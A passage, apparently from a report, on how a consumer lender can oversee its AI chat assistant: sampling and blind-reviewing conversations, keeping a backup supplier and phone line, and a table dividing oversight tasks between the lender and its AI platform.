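The lender has to pay for its own expertise, and European supervisors already doubt that many financial firms have enough to use compliance software well. The lender does not need a team of AI researchers. At two minutes each, one employee can read 200 conversations a week in less than seven hours. Which conversations the employee reads matters more than how many, because a random sample will contain very few misses. The employee should mostly read those about hardship, cancellation and missed payments, and compare some of them with what later happened in the loan accounts.

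Reviewers also make mistakes. *Regulatory Markets* cites research showing that even experts can trust AI recommendations too much, and some evidence that people are more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when it comes with an explanation. So the reviewer should judge each conversation before seeing the filter's verdict. A manager could also slip in a few conversations with known errors each month to see how many the reviewer catches.

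The reviewer also needs the authority to act. TD Bank's staff understood the gaps in its monitoring, but their managers would not pay to close them. At the lender, the reviewer should be able to stop the assistant from answering questions on a subject without permission from whoever is responsible for sales.

### A backup that works on the day

A second supplier protects the lender only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. An account on another platform is little help if both accounts use the same model and that model is withdrawn, as Fable 5 was. Staff could also weaken the filter by copying their Bedrock settings to Foundry in an emergency.

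The lender can find such problems by moving a small share of its traffic to the backup for an hour every few months. It should first run its 200 false answers and some date changes through the new combination of model, filter and tools. Paying engineers to maintain two systems may be more than a small lender can afford.

A phone line is cheaper, but it cannot replace the assistant entirely. If the million conversations in the earlier example are a year's worth, the assistant handles about 2,700 a day. The lender would need about 46 people to answer them all by phone if each took 60 calls a day. If only 5% are urgent, such as a payment due tomorrow, three people could answer those. The lender would have to decide in advance which requests count as urgent and tell borrowers that the others can wait. Otherwise, urgent callers may be stuck on hold behind people who want a copy of a statement.

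### What the lender can hand over

The division below assumes that the platform keeps usable records and that at least one of the lender's employees can run the tests. A lender without such an employee should limit its assistant to answering simple questions from approved text and leave payment dates to its staff.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating filters against new attacks | Hand over | The platform sees attacks on thousands of deployers, and the lender cannot change the filter itself |
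| Scanning uploaded pictures for child abuse images | Hand over | The definition does not depend on the lender's business, and the lender cannot lawfully collect examples for a test |
| Filtering abuse and messages about self-harm | Hand over and test | The platform has better filters than the lender could build, but a wrong setting or an unsupported language could block someone who needs help |
| Checking replies against the loan terms | Hand over and test | The platform supplies the tool, but only the lender can tell whether it catches wrong answers about its own loans |
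| Storing logs | Hand over and test | Storage is routine, but the lender should confirm that it can find a six-month-old conversation and that no filter results are missing |
| Deciding what counts as harm and what the assistant may change | Keep | These decisions depend on the lender's products, its borrowers and local law |
| Comparing conversations with loan accounts | Keep | Much of the harm appears only in the accounts, which the platform does not see |
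| Switching off the assistant and starting the backup | Keep | The lender may need to act when the platform is down or its owner disagrees |
| Correcting accounts, compensating borrowers and answering to the regulator | Keep | The borrower's contract is with the lender, and the law holds the lender responsible |
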